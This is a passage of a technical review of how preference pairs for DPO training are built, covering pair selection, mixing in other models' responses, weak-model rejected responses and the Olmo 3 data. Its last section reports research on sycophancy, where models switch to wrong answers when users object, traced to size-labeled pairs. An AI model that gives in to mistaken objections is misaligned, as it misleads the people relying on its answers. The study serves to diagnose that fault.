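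The best pairs for an AI judge may therefore be those where the judge clearly prefers one response and the policy is undecided or wrong. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this form. For each possible pair, it multiplies the gap in an outside score by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the DPO margin with the higher-scoring response as chosen, and it keeps the pair with the largest product. The second factor is the DPO weight, which is largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. If all margins are zero, the rule pairs the best response with the worst by the outside score.

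The test used Llama-2-7B, with 10 responses per prompt, to write in the style of particular users. The outside score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote. On news headlines, the average overlap was 0.251 when pairing the best and worst responses by ROUGE, and 0.264 when the selection also considered the policy's uncertainty. On abstracts, the two rules scored almost the same, at 0.4478 and 0.4482. Both beat pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implied rewards, which scored 0.196 on headlines and 0.417 on abstracts. Most of the improvement thus came from using an outside score, and the policy's uncertainty added little. Selecting new pairs after each pass over the data brought no clear benefit.

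ROUGE compares each response with a known answer, so this test doesn't show how the rule performs when a judge mislabels near-ties. With an AI judge, the rule would also require a score for every response in the pool, as best versus worst does, and avoiding that scoring is the main advantage of random pairs.

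## Mixing in responses from other models

Best-versus-worst, random and active pairing can only draw on the responses in the candidate pool. If the policy wrote them all and they are nearly alike, no pairing rule can produce a pair with a wide quality gap. Adding responses from other models widens the pool, but these responses are off-policy, and their style can reveal which model wrote them.

### What outside responses add to the pool

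*AIR* drew responses from 17 open models, including the policy. Its judge's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, ranged from 3.59 for Phi-3-mini to 7.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. The policy, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been trained on worked examples but not yet on preferences, and it averaged 6.69. Nine of the 16 other models averaged higher than the policy and seven averaged lower, with most of the 16 within half a point of it.

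In the simple normal model of judge error, pairing the policy's responses with another model's can make the labels more accurate. Suppose the spread in quality of the policy's responses has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, so that the judge mislabels 40% of random pairs of them. If each is instead paired with a response from a model whose responses vary just as little in quality but are better on average by one standard deviation of the original spread, the judge mislabels only 19% of pairs. If the other model's responses are no better on average but vary as widely as the policy's originally did, the judge mislabels 25%.

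In the pairs behind the 19% figure, the judge picks the outside response 81% of the time, so the policy can largely fit the labels by learning to sound like the other model. When the outside responses vary in quality around the policy's own level, the judge picks each source half the time, and knowing the source doesn't help predict the label.

### Pushing down a response the policy would never write

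*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a response is from what a policy would write itself. For each token, it divides the policy's probability for that token by the average probability of a token the policy samples itself, then takes the geometric mean over the response. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses scored 1.01 and Gemma-2-9B's scored 0.91. Responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, scored 0.60 under Llama and 0.54 under Gemma. The shortfall compounds with each token, so a response of a few hundred tokens is vastly less likely than one the policy would write itself.

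If such a response is the rejected one, DPO pushes it down further, and the probability has to go somewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where. Take a single choice among several options. The model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $\pi_i$. The gradient step that makes the rejected option less likely lowers its logit and raises the logit of every other option in proportion to $\pi_i$. Once the probabilities again add up to one, another option's log-probability has changed, to first order, by

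$$\Delta \log \pi_i \propto \pi_i + \pi_- - \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

where $\pi_-$ is the probability of the rejected option. If $\pi_-$ is nearly zero, an option gains only if its own probability exceeds the sum of squares. When one option dominates, it is usually the only one that does. The table shows an exact calculation for four options and one step of size 1 on the logits.

| Option | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
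|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nine, nearly all from B and C. If people prefer B, this makes the policy worse. Rejecting A, which the policy writes often, raises the probability of all the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the pattern from rejecting D the squeezing effect. They show that the rejected option is guaranteed to fall and the most likely of the others is guaranteed to rise. The remaining options only tend to fall, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and the rejected option is less likely.

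The table leaves out the chosen response. At the first word where the two responses differ, their contexts are still the same, so DPO raises the chosen word's logit, lowers the rejected word's, and leaves the rest alone, with no squeezing. After that word, the contexts differ and the chosen response no longer cancels the squeeze. But the policy hardly ever reaches the contexts of an outside response's later words, so squeezing there affects users only through parameters that these contexts share with ordinary ones. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than the single-choice case. In their experiments, the probability of both responses fell during off-policy DPO, as did that of every similar response they tracked.

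The symptom is the same as in likelihood displacement, but there the two responses are too similar, and here the rejected one is too remote. The DPO weight starts at one half for every pair, so it gives little protection at first. It falls as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same analysis to models that also read images, argues that it often doesn't fall far enough. Even when the policy already gives the rejected response a low probability (an "easy negative") and the loss on the pair is small, that response still contributes a disproportionately large and noisy gradient.

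Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's problems to the loss being more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's, by a factor of $\pi(y^+)/\pi(y^-)$. This ratio is less meaningful than it seems, because the loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so a 10% change in either probability affects it by the same amount. Their simulation, which had 100 possible responses, is more useful. When pairs were drawn uniformly from all 100, DPO's largest updates could fall far from both the responses the policy favored and the ones the simulated annotator preferred. When pairs were drawn from the policy itself, DPO behaved much like standard reinforcement learning.

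### Pairs that cross between sources

Given all this, one would expect on-policy pairs to do best. He and colleagues found the opposite. They compared these ways of pairing the four on-policy and four outside responses to each prompt:

- only outside responses with each other
- one on-policy response added to the four outside ones, with any two of the five forming a pair
- one on-policy response against each of the four outside ones, so that every pair crosses between sources
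- only on-policy responses with each other

Each version used four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of score margins. The policy trained with crossing pairs did best, averaging 1.38 points higher across the benchmarks than the policy trained with outside pairs and 2.56 points higher than the one trained with on-policy pairs.

The crossing pairs may have had wider quality gaps than the other pairs, even though equal margins rule out wider score gaps as the reason they won. In the normal model, a score gap of 2 points implies an expected quality gap of $2r^2$, where $r$ is the judge's within-prompt correlation. The expected quality gap is therefore 1.3 points at $r = 0.8$ but only 0.2 points at $r = 0.3$. When one model's answers are much alike, $r$ is low, and a 2-point gap between two of them is mostly judge error. The on-policy pairs therefore probably had more wrong labels than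 the others.

Higher absolute scores may also explain the gain. In a separate test, He and colleagues held the margins steady and varied the chosen response's score. Policies trained on pairs where it scored 8 or 9 averaged 9.35 points higher than policies trained on pairs where it scored 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. Nine of the outside models wrote better answers than the policy on average, so pairs that include them may contain better text. In a stepwise run with 14,000 pairs, He and colleagues added crossing pairs after applying rules for margin and absolute score. The average rose from 43.96 to 44.61, a much smaller gain than in the first comparison.

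He and colleagues also tested different score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. Gaps of 2 or 3 points did best, beating gaps of 1 point by 1.29 on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. On Arena-Hard, the differences were 0.2 and 11.8 points, so very wide gaps did far more harm than narrow ones. They attributed this to overfitting. In a pool like theirs, a gap of 4 points requires a very bad rejected response, probably often from one of the weakest outside models, so the harm may have the same cause as the harm from rejecting the worst of several hundred samples.

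### When one source always wins

In the crossing pairs, the chosen response could come from either source. He and colleagues also trained on pairs where it always came from the same source. They kept half the responses on-policy and paired high-scoring chosen responses with low-scoring rejected ones, so the labels agreed with the judge.

| Training pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
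| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 |
| Crossing, either source chosen | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 |
| Crossing, on-policy always chosen | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 |
| Crossing, outside always chosen | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 |

Nearly all the benefit of training disappeared when the outside response was always the chosen one. On LiveBench, whose questions have checkable answers, both one-sided versions made the policy worse than the starting model.

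He and colleagues suspect a shortcut. All the on-policy responses come from one model and share its habits, so when they are always on the same side, the policy can separate the pairs by style and never has to learn what makes an answer good. They did not test this directly, but the DPO gradient makes it plausible. Suppose outside responses differ from the policy's by the same amount $s$ in some feature of style, and the judge picks the outside one in a share $c$ of the pairs. At the start of training, the average push on that feature is proportional to

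$$(2c - 1)\,s$$

The pushes cancel at $c = 0.5$. At 0.81, as in the example above, 62% of the push remains, and at 1 all of it remains. Learning style also weakens any training signal about quality. Once the policy has learned enough style to give every pair a margin of 2, the DPO weight, which scales both signals, is a quarter of its starting value.

The style is easy to spot. In the *AIR* pool, Gemma-2-27B's responses averaged 1,002 tokens and the policy's averaged 318, so length alone would often identify the source.

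A shortcut doesn't explain why rejecting the policy's own responses was so much worse than choosing them. He et al. point out that rejecting them lowers the probability of the policy's own output on every pair. The lost probability spreads over all the alternatives, including bad ones, as in the last column of the table of options. The chosen responses can't gain much of it, because the policy was very unlikely to write them.

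Wang, Li and colleagues ran into the same problem. They took the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy, and dropped every pair in which the reward model scored the policy's response higher. This worked worse than on-policy data alone, though they give no figures. They argue that the policy sometimes writes the better answer, and that forcing its rejection adds noise. But their filter had already removed those pairs, so no wrong labels remained by the reward model's scores. Removing them also meant that the policy's own style never won, which leaves $c = 1$ and makes the shortcut the better explanation.

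Taking every rejected response from one source isn't always harmful. The self-rewarding runs did better when they used the initial model's old responses as rejected, perhaps because an earlier version of the policy writes much like the current one and $s$ is small.

Before training, a developer can check for the shortcut by counting how often each source supplies the chosen response, and can drop pairs until the counts are even. It also helps to count by length and formatting, since several outside models may share a habit that the policy lacks. During training, the developer can track the pairs in which the source that usually wins lost. If the policy's margin turns negative on these pairs while it keeps growing on the others, the policy is learning to favor a source.

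### Borrowing only the opening words

*InCo-DPO* addresses this problem by having the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, write only the first 2 to 8 tokens of each response. The policy writes the rest, at a slightly lower sampling temperature than usual so that it stays close to its normal output. ArmoRM scores five such responses per prompt, and the best and worst form the pair. Both responses are produced the same way, so the source can't predict the label.

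A few tokens are enough because an opening often commits the writer to a kind of answer. Asked to describe an event in which it had a positive impact on someone's life, Gemma-2-9B replied that it was a language model and had no personal experiences. Given the opening "A few years ago", it told a story about tutoring a girl in math, and the reward rose from 0.08 to 0.23. (The story is made up, and the refusal was true. Better scores from this method partly reflect what the reward model happens to like.)

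The hybrid responses kept most of the outside model's advantage in reward. For Gemma, the average reward was 0.147 for on-policy responses, 0.151 for Qwen's and 0.150 for the hybrids. Consistency with the policy fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the Arena-Hard score in parentheses.

| Responses in the training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
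|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% (21.2) | 47.9% (41.1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B's only | 46.9% (35.1) | 65.8% (54.6) |
| On-policy only | 48.1% (35.2) | 68.4% (56.8) |
| Policy continues Qwen's opening | 50.6% (37.9) | 71.9% (60.8) |

The gains over on-policy pairs are 2.5 to 4 points, roughly twice the standard error of a single AlpacaEval win rate. Wang, Li and colleagues also searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their own method but took the settings for on-policy training from an earlier study, which slightly favors their method. But the method also won with two other prompt sets and two other outside models. Training Gemma on complete responses from one of these models, Athene-70B, gave a win rate of 57.2%, 11 points below on-policy training, while using only Athene's openings gave 70.1%.

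Longer openings did not help. The reward rose quickly as the opening grew to about 10 tokens, rose slowly after that, and fell beyond 50, while consistency with the policy kept declining. Asking the policy to rewrite Qwen's complete answer in its own words raised the reward to 0.151 but lowered consistency to 0.68. With ordinary DPO, the win rate was 68.4%, the same as for on-policy pairs.

### Mixing whole pairs

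In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) describe a training set made up of equal numbers of on-policy pairs and outside pairs. Apparently no pair combines an on-policy response with an outside one, so the source can't predict the label within a pair. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, and every method used the same number of pairs. For UltraFeedback, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled the preferences. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

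| Policy and prompts | Start | Outside pairs | On-policy pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.52% | 14.23% | 15.17% | 20.64% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.52% | 14.74% | 15.26% | 21.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.36% | 27.87% | 27.28% | 29.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.36% | 24.81% | 25.09% | 29.12% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over training on a single source matches the two Tülu rows. The average gain was 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. The mixture also scored higher on eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense with checkable answers, by about 1 to 1.5 points on UltraFeedback. An even split did better than the other proportions tested.

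Li and Khashabi think the mixture works because the two sources help with different tasks. They sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by type and compared training on on-policy pairs with training on outside pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On-policy pairs did better on math (by 5.72 points) and coding (7.02), but worse on creative writing (2.85) and personal recommendations (3.29). A policy may need to train on its own mistakes when an answer is either right or wrong, and may gain more from training on other approaches when many answers are good. This pattern is suggestive at best, because even a category with 200 of AlpacaEval's prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the two deficits could easily be noise.

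They also checked whether the policy could produce the variety itself. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.94% to 26.18%, and prompting the policy for answers unlike its earlier ones lowered it to 21.41%. Both changes made the responses more varied but worse. Outside responses add variety without this loss. The mixed dataset had a much higher average reward than any of the on-policy ones, so again it is hard to tell whether variety or quality raised the win rate. Quality seems to matter more. When Li and Khashabi trained on selected parts of UltraFeedback, picking pairs by total reward usually beat picking them by reward gap, dissimilarity, or how likely the policy was to write them. Filtering the outside half of the mixture for quality raised the win rate further.

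### Why the results differ

Tülu 3, a 2024 project, supplied the starting model for *AIR* and for half of the *SIMPLEMIX* runs, but the two papers cite its report for conflicting conclusions. *AIR* cites it as support for on-policy responses, while *SIMPLEMIX* cites it among works that found little benefit from on-policy training. *SIMPLEMIX* adds that much of this literature compares DPO on fixed data with a reinforcement-learning method on fresh data, so the algorithm changes along with the source of the data.

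The newer studies have consistent results on mixing. Mixtures beat either source alone in *AIR* and *SIMPLEMIX*, the hybrids beat both in *InCo-DPO*, and the two studies that always chose the outside response both got poor results. The studies differ on which source is better alone. Outside pairs beat on-policy pairs by 1.18 points in *AIR*, the two were about equal in *SIMPLEMIX*, and on-policy pairs had a small lead in the main *InCo-DPO* runs. For a lightly trained Mistral model, however, Wang, Li and colleagues found that pairs from Qwen2.5-72B did much better than the model's own.

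That exception fits an explanation in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a policy with little preference training rarely produces good answers, so it first has to train on good answers from elsewhere, and that it later gains more from training on comparisons between its own answers. They trained several models for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with either UltraFeedback's responses or fresh on-policy ones. PairRM labeled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before and after one round.

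| Policy at the start of the round | Before | After outside pairs | After on-policy pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | 27.73% | 34.04% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, no preference training | 8.12% | 20.77% | 13.70% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round of outside pairs | 20.77% | 23.77% | 33.28% | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round of on-policy pairs | 13.70% | 22.22% | 19.16% | 58% |
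| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | 5.97% | 4.21% | 23% |

The last column shows the result of a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two policy responses with each of two outside responses. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons across all prompts, Sun and colleagues recommend on-policy pairs. Otherwise, they recommend outside pairs. This rule picks the better source in all five rows except the fourth. The result depends on the judge and the outside pool as much as on the policy.

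The effect of mixing in outside responses depends a great deal on which models wrote them. This study and *InCo-DPO* both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. Outside pairs trailed on-policy pairs by 6.3 points with UltraFeedback's older responses, but by only 1.2 with responses from Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison is rough because the reward model and training settings also differed, and on-policy training itself did 14 points better in *InCo-DPO*. Still, a finding that outside responses don't help may only mean that the outside models were not good enough.

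Better responses don't always help more, though. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. These pairs added 5.4 points to the untrained Zephyr, about as much as its own responses did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback's, which came from many sources. After Zephyr had trained on a round of outside pairs, Llama's responses helped more, adding 8.6 points compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's.

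None of these policies has more than 9 billion parameters, and none trained for more than two rounds. In a single round, Zephyr went from needing outside pairs to gaining four times as much from its own, so a mixing rule that suits the first round may be wrong in the second. Rerunning the comparison each round takes four judge calls per prompt, and a few hundred prompts would be enough to detect when the policy has surpassed its outside pool.

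## Rejected responses from weaker models or deliberate degradation

However a developer mixes the candidate pool, a judge still has to label the pairs, and its errors end up in the training data. The developer can instead construct pairs so that the label is set in advance. If a capable model and a much weaker one both answer a prompt, the capable model's answer is probably better, so it can be marked as preferred without a judge. The developer can also ask one model for a good answer and then a bad one, or have a model improve or spoil an existing answer. These labels are usually right, but the two answers also differ in ways other than quality because they were produced differently, and the policy trains on those differences too.

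### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the main case for weaker models. They claim that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it already writes better ones itself. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y^+) > \mu(x,y^-)$ that meet two conditions:

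1. The chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write, so fine-tuning the policy to imitate it does harm, or at best nothing.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the policy better than the chosen response.

The claim as stated is only that such pairs exist, so no single failure could refute it. The experiments have to show how easy these pairs are to find.

The cleanest experiment used a trait that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

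| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating the chosen responses reduced the policy's number of headings toward three. DPO with the same chosen responses increased it far beyond anything in the data, until the policy was turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs set a direction for the policy to move in but no limit, which is useful if the direction is accuracy but a nuisance for most other traits.

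A second experiment targeted general quality, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as chosen with rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small but in the predicted directions. This version is also the easiest to repeat every round, because the chosen responses are on-policy.

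For the main result, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Tülu 3's own preference data comes from a pool of models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the about 265,000 prompts but, without using a judge, took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

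| Preference data | Chosen model alone | Rejected model alone | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | | | 63.0 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.4 points, which is best read as a tie, but the small models needed only about 6% of the computation to write their responses. The recipe also matched judged data on a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

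The small models were weak only on average, though. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B solves 63.1%. The policy solved 31.2% before training and 42.6% after, so it may simply have learned from a model that was better at math. The grade-school math results are more convincing evidence that the policy can improve without a stronger model's responses. Llama-3.2-3B and the policy started about equal, at 75.7% and 76.0%, and training on Llama's responses raised the policy to 81.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves only 66.2%, but training on its responses still raised the policy to 79.8%.

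Geng and colleagues then trained the same policy on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average GPT-4o scores grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the policy worse than it started. In those runs, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

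### How often the weaker model's answer is better

A larger model doesn't give the better response to every prompt. Geng and colleagues' best set of pairs used Qwen2.5 3B's responses as chosen and Qwen2.5 1.5B's as rejected. When they had GPT-4o relabel these pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of them.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the remaining 19.5% is only a rough estimate of the size rule's error rate. If GPT-4o mislabeled 10% of these pairs, and its mistakes were unrelated to size, the size rule would be wrong on about 12%. But GPT-4o and the size rule may be wrong on some of the same pairs, for instance where both pick the more detailed answer. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If GPT-4o did no better than that here, the size rule would differ from the annotators on at least 15% of pairs. An error rate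 between 12% and 20% is a reasonable guess, which leaves 60% to 76% of the training push. In the simple normal model, that is about as good as random pairs labeled by a strong judge. A wider gap in size should give fewer errors.

Correcting the labels did not help. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on labels based on model size. It did worse on AlpacaEval 2, where its answers were around 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

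This error rate also stays the same from round to round, because the quality gap between two outside models doesn't change. If the policy instead supplies the chosen response and a fixed weaker model supplies the rejected one, the labels should become more accurate as the policy improves, but the policy may have less to learn from them.

### Olmo 3's preference data

Within months, the method was used in a full-scale release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. One version reasons at length before answering, and another answers directly.

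For the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The Olmo team did this partly because a judged pool needs many different models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning. They filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and for claims to be another developer's model, but not the rejected ones, since a flaw there might add a useful contrast.

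Qwen3 32B's responses weren't weak data in Geng's sense, since the model averaged 83.2 over ten benchmarks and the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 70.3. Training the policy to imitate those responses lowered its average to 64.5, with drops on all ten benchmarks. The Olmo team conjecture that this happened because the policy had already trained on better examples. DPO with the same responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected instead raised the average to 72.9.

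For the version that answers directly, they compared this method with judged pools. They first updated an older pipeline, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using newer models to write the responses.

| Preference data | Average of 9 | AlpacaEval 2 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
| Older judged dataset | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| New judged pool, mostly strong models | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
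| The same, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

Using a better judge and better models did not improve the average score over the old data. The Olmo team think nearly all the models had become so good that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed in any useful way. Later preference rounds have a similar problem, though here the responses came from several different models. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse, in two steps, added two points.

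The average hides differences between benchmarks. Using the pool of strong models raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points over the older data and lowered scores mainly on reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and on following exact instructions. So the close pairs did teach the policy something about chat. Combining both methods beat the unjudged pairs alone by 2.8 points, and about two thirds of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard.

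### A gap between models and a gap within a pair

A wide gap between two models doesn't guarantee a wide gap in any one pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, separate the two. The generator-level delta is the difference in ability between the model that writes the chosen responses and the one that writes the rejected ones. The sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two responses in one pair. To measure it, they had gpt-oss-120b rate each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

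- whether it sticks to the facts given in the problem
- whether the overall plan makes sense
- whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence)
- whether the calculations are right
- how little of it is padding

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on 16,500 math problems. They first confirmed the basic effect. DPO on pairs from two small models, with s1-7B's responses preferred to s1-3B's, helped about as much as DPO on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with final answers checked by a program. Training the policy to imitate s1-7B's solutions made it worse.

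They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and generated the chosen responses with better models, up to a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Scores on math, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, while scores on science and code rose steadily. The gap between generators thus predicted gains only outside the training subject, possibly because the policy was already good at math.

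The average gap within pairs grew as well. For step coherence, it rose from 0.96 with s1-7B as the chosen model to 1.60 with s1-14B and 2.08 with the largest Nemotron. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains on science and code to this increase. But the two gaps grew together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered. The gap in step coherence was already 2.01 with Nemotron-8B as the chosen model, and a model six times as large barely increased it.

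In a more direct test of the sample-level gap, they kept s1-32B and s1-3B as the generators and trained only on the pairs with the widest gaps. On hard math problems, training on the 5,000 widest pairs scored within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500, whichever of the five qualities was used to measure the gap. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by. This shows that most of the data added little, though a random 5,000 might also have come close. Selecting pairs this way also means using the judge again, since it has to rate every response.

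The correctness of the final answer mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues sampled Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems and trained the policy on each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers. The policy started at about 71.1% on math. It improved most, to 73.0%, when the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and least, to 71.9%, when both were wrong. It improved even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning.

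That doesn't explain the last result. Solutions that end in a wrong answer presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer them should have hurt performance, as reversing the labels did in Geng's experiment. Some of the gain probably came from chance or from something unrelated to the labels, such as the effect of any further training on math. Without a run on randomly labeled pairs, we can't tell how much of the 73.0% is due to the contrast.

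### What the policy learns when the source is the label

Labeling by source changes what DPO aims for. Suppose one model, with distribution $p_C$, writes every chosen response, and another, with distribution $p_R$, writes every rejected one. Take a pair in random order. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen response are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

DPO fits $\sigma(m)$ to the corresponding probability. With unlimited data and training, the implied reward of a response therefore becomes $\log(p_C/p_R)$, apart from a constant, and the policy becomes

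$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula has no term for quality. A judge's labels tie the reward to the judge's standard of quality, however biased, while labels assigned by source tie it to every difference between the two models. Distinguishing the sources is therefore the training task itself, whereas in mixed pools learning a source's style was a shortcut.

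The formula also accounts for the 81 headings. Suppose 40% of the chosen model's answers have some trait, compared with 20% of the rejected model's and 30% of the policy's before training. At $\beta = 1$, the fully trained policy shows the trait in 53% of its answers, which exceeds even the chosen model's 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it shows the trait in almost all of its answers, though real training stops long before that point.

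Why, then, does the policy usually get better? Geng and colleagues offer a proof for a much simpler learner. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it sorts random points into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. One direction, $\theta^*$, sorts every point correctly, and a model's accuracy depends only on the cosine of its angle to $\theta^*$. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student's cosine, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for those of the two teachers. For each point, training raises the probability of the chosen teacher's label and lowers that of the rejected teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the pushes cancel. On average, the student moves along $v$, the difference between the teachers' directions, and its cosine at first improves at a rate proportional to

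$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle \theta_0^\perp, v^\perp \rangle$$

The symbol $\perp$ marks the part of the student's direction, or of $v$, at right angles to $\theta^*$. For the student, this part is its error. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The second term does harm only if the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's error. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the second term nearly vanishes and most pairs of teachers help. Training still has to stop before the teachers' errors build up. In the Olmo team's experiments, AlpacaEval scores similarly peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 unjudged pairs.

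The proof also suggests that as the policy improves, less overlap between the teachers' errors and its own is enough for training to make it worse. A student with a cosine of 0.6 sorts about 70% of points correctly, and one with a cosine of 0.95 sorts about 90%. By the formula, training starts to harm the better student at a quarter of the overlap that harms the weaker one.

Language models don't have unrelated errors. They learn from much the same text, and some of their faults increase with size.

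### A fault that grows with size

One such fault is giving in to a user who wrongly objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced it to Olmo 3's preference data. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, objected in one of 11 ways ("Are you sure?" was among the mildest), and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

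The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it. The training data were 125,000 pairs labeled by model size, 125,000 labeled by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. Blank and colleagues retrained the model on each of the two larger sets separately. Training on only the size-labeled pairs gave a rate of 35%, while training on only the GPT-4.1-labeled pairs produced less than half of the increase seen with the full data. When they reversed the labels on the size-labeled pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

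Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. To test whether this difference was the cause, Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on pairs from various Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' rates, in line with the formula above.

The training pairs look harmless. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and the model never gives in on a fact in those. The chosen responses endorse the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.9% against 6.4%. Blank and colleagues used a detection method to find the pairs most responsible for the behavior, but removing as many as 60,000 of them made no difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

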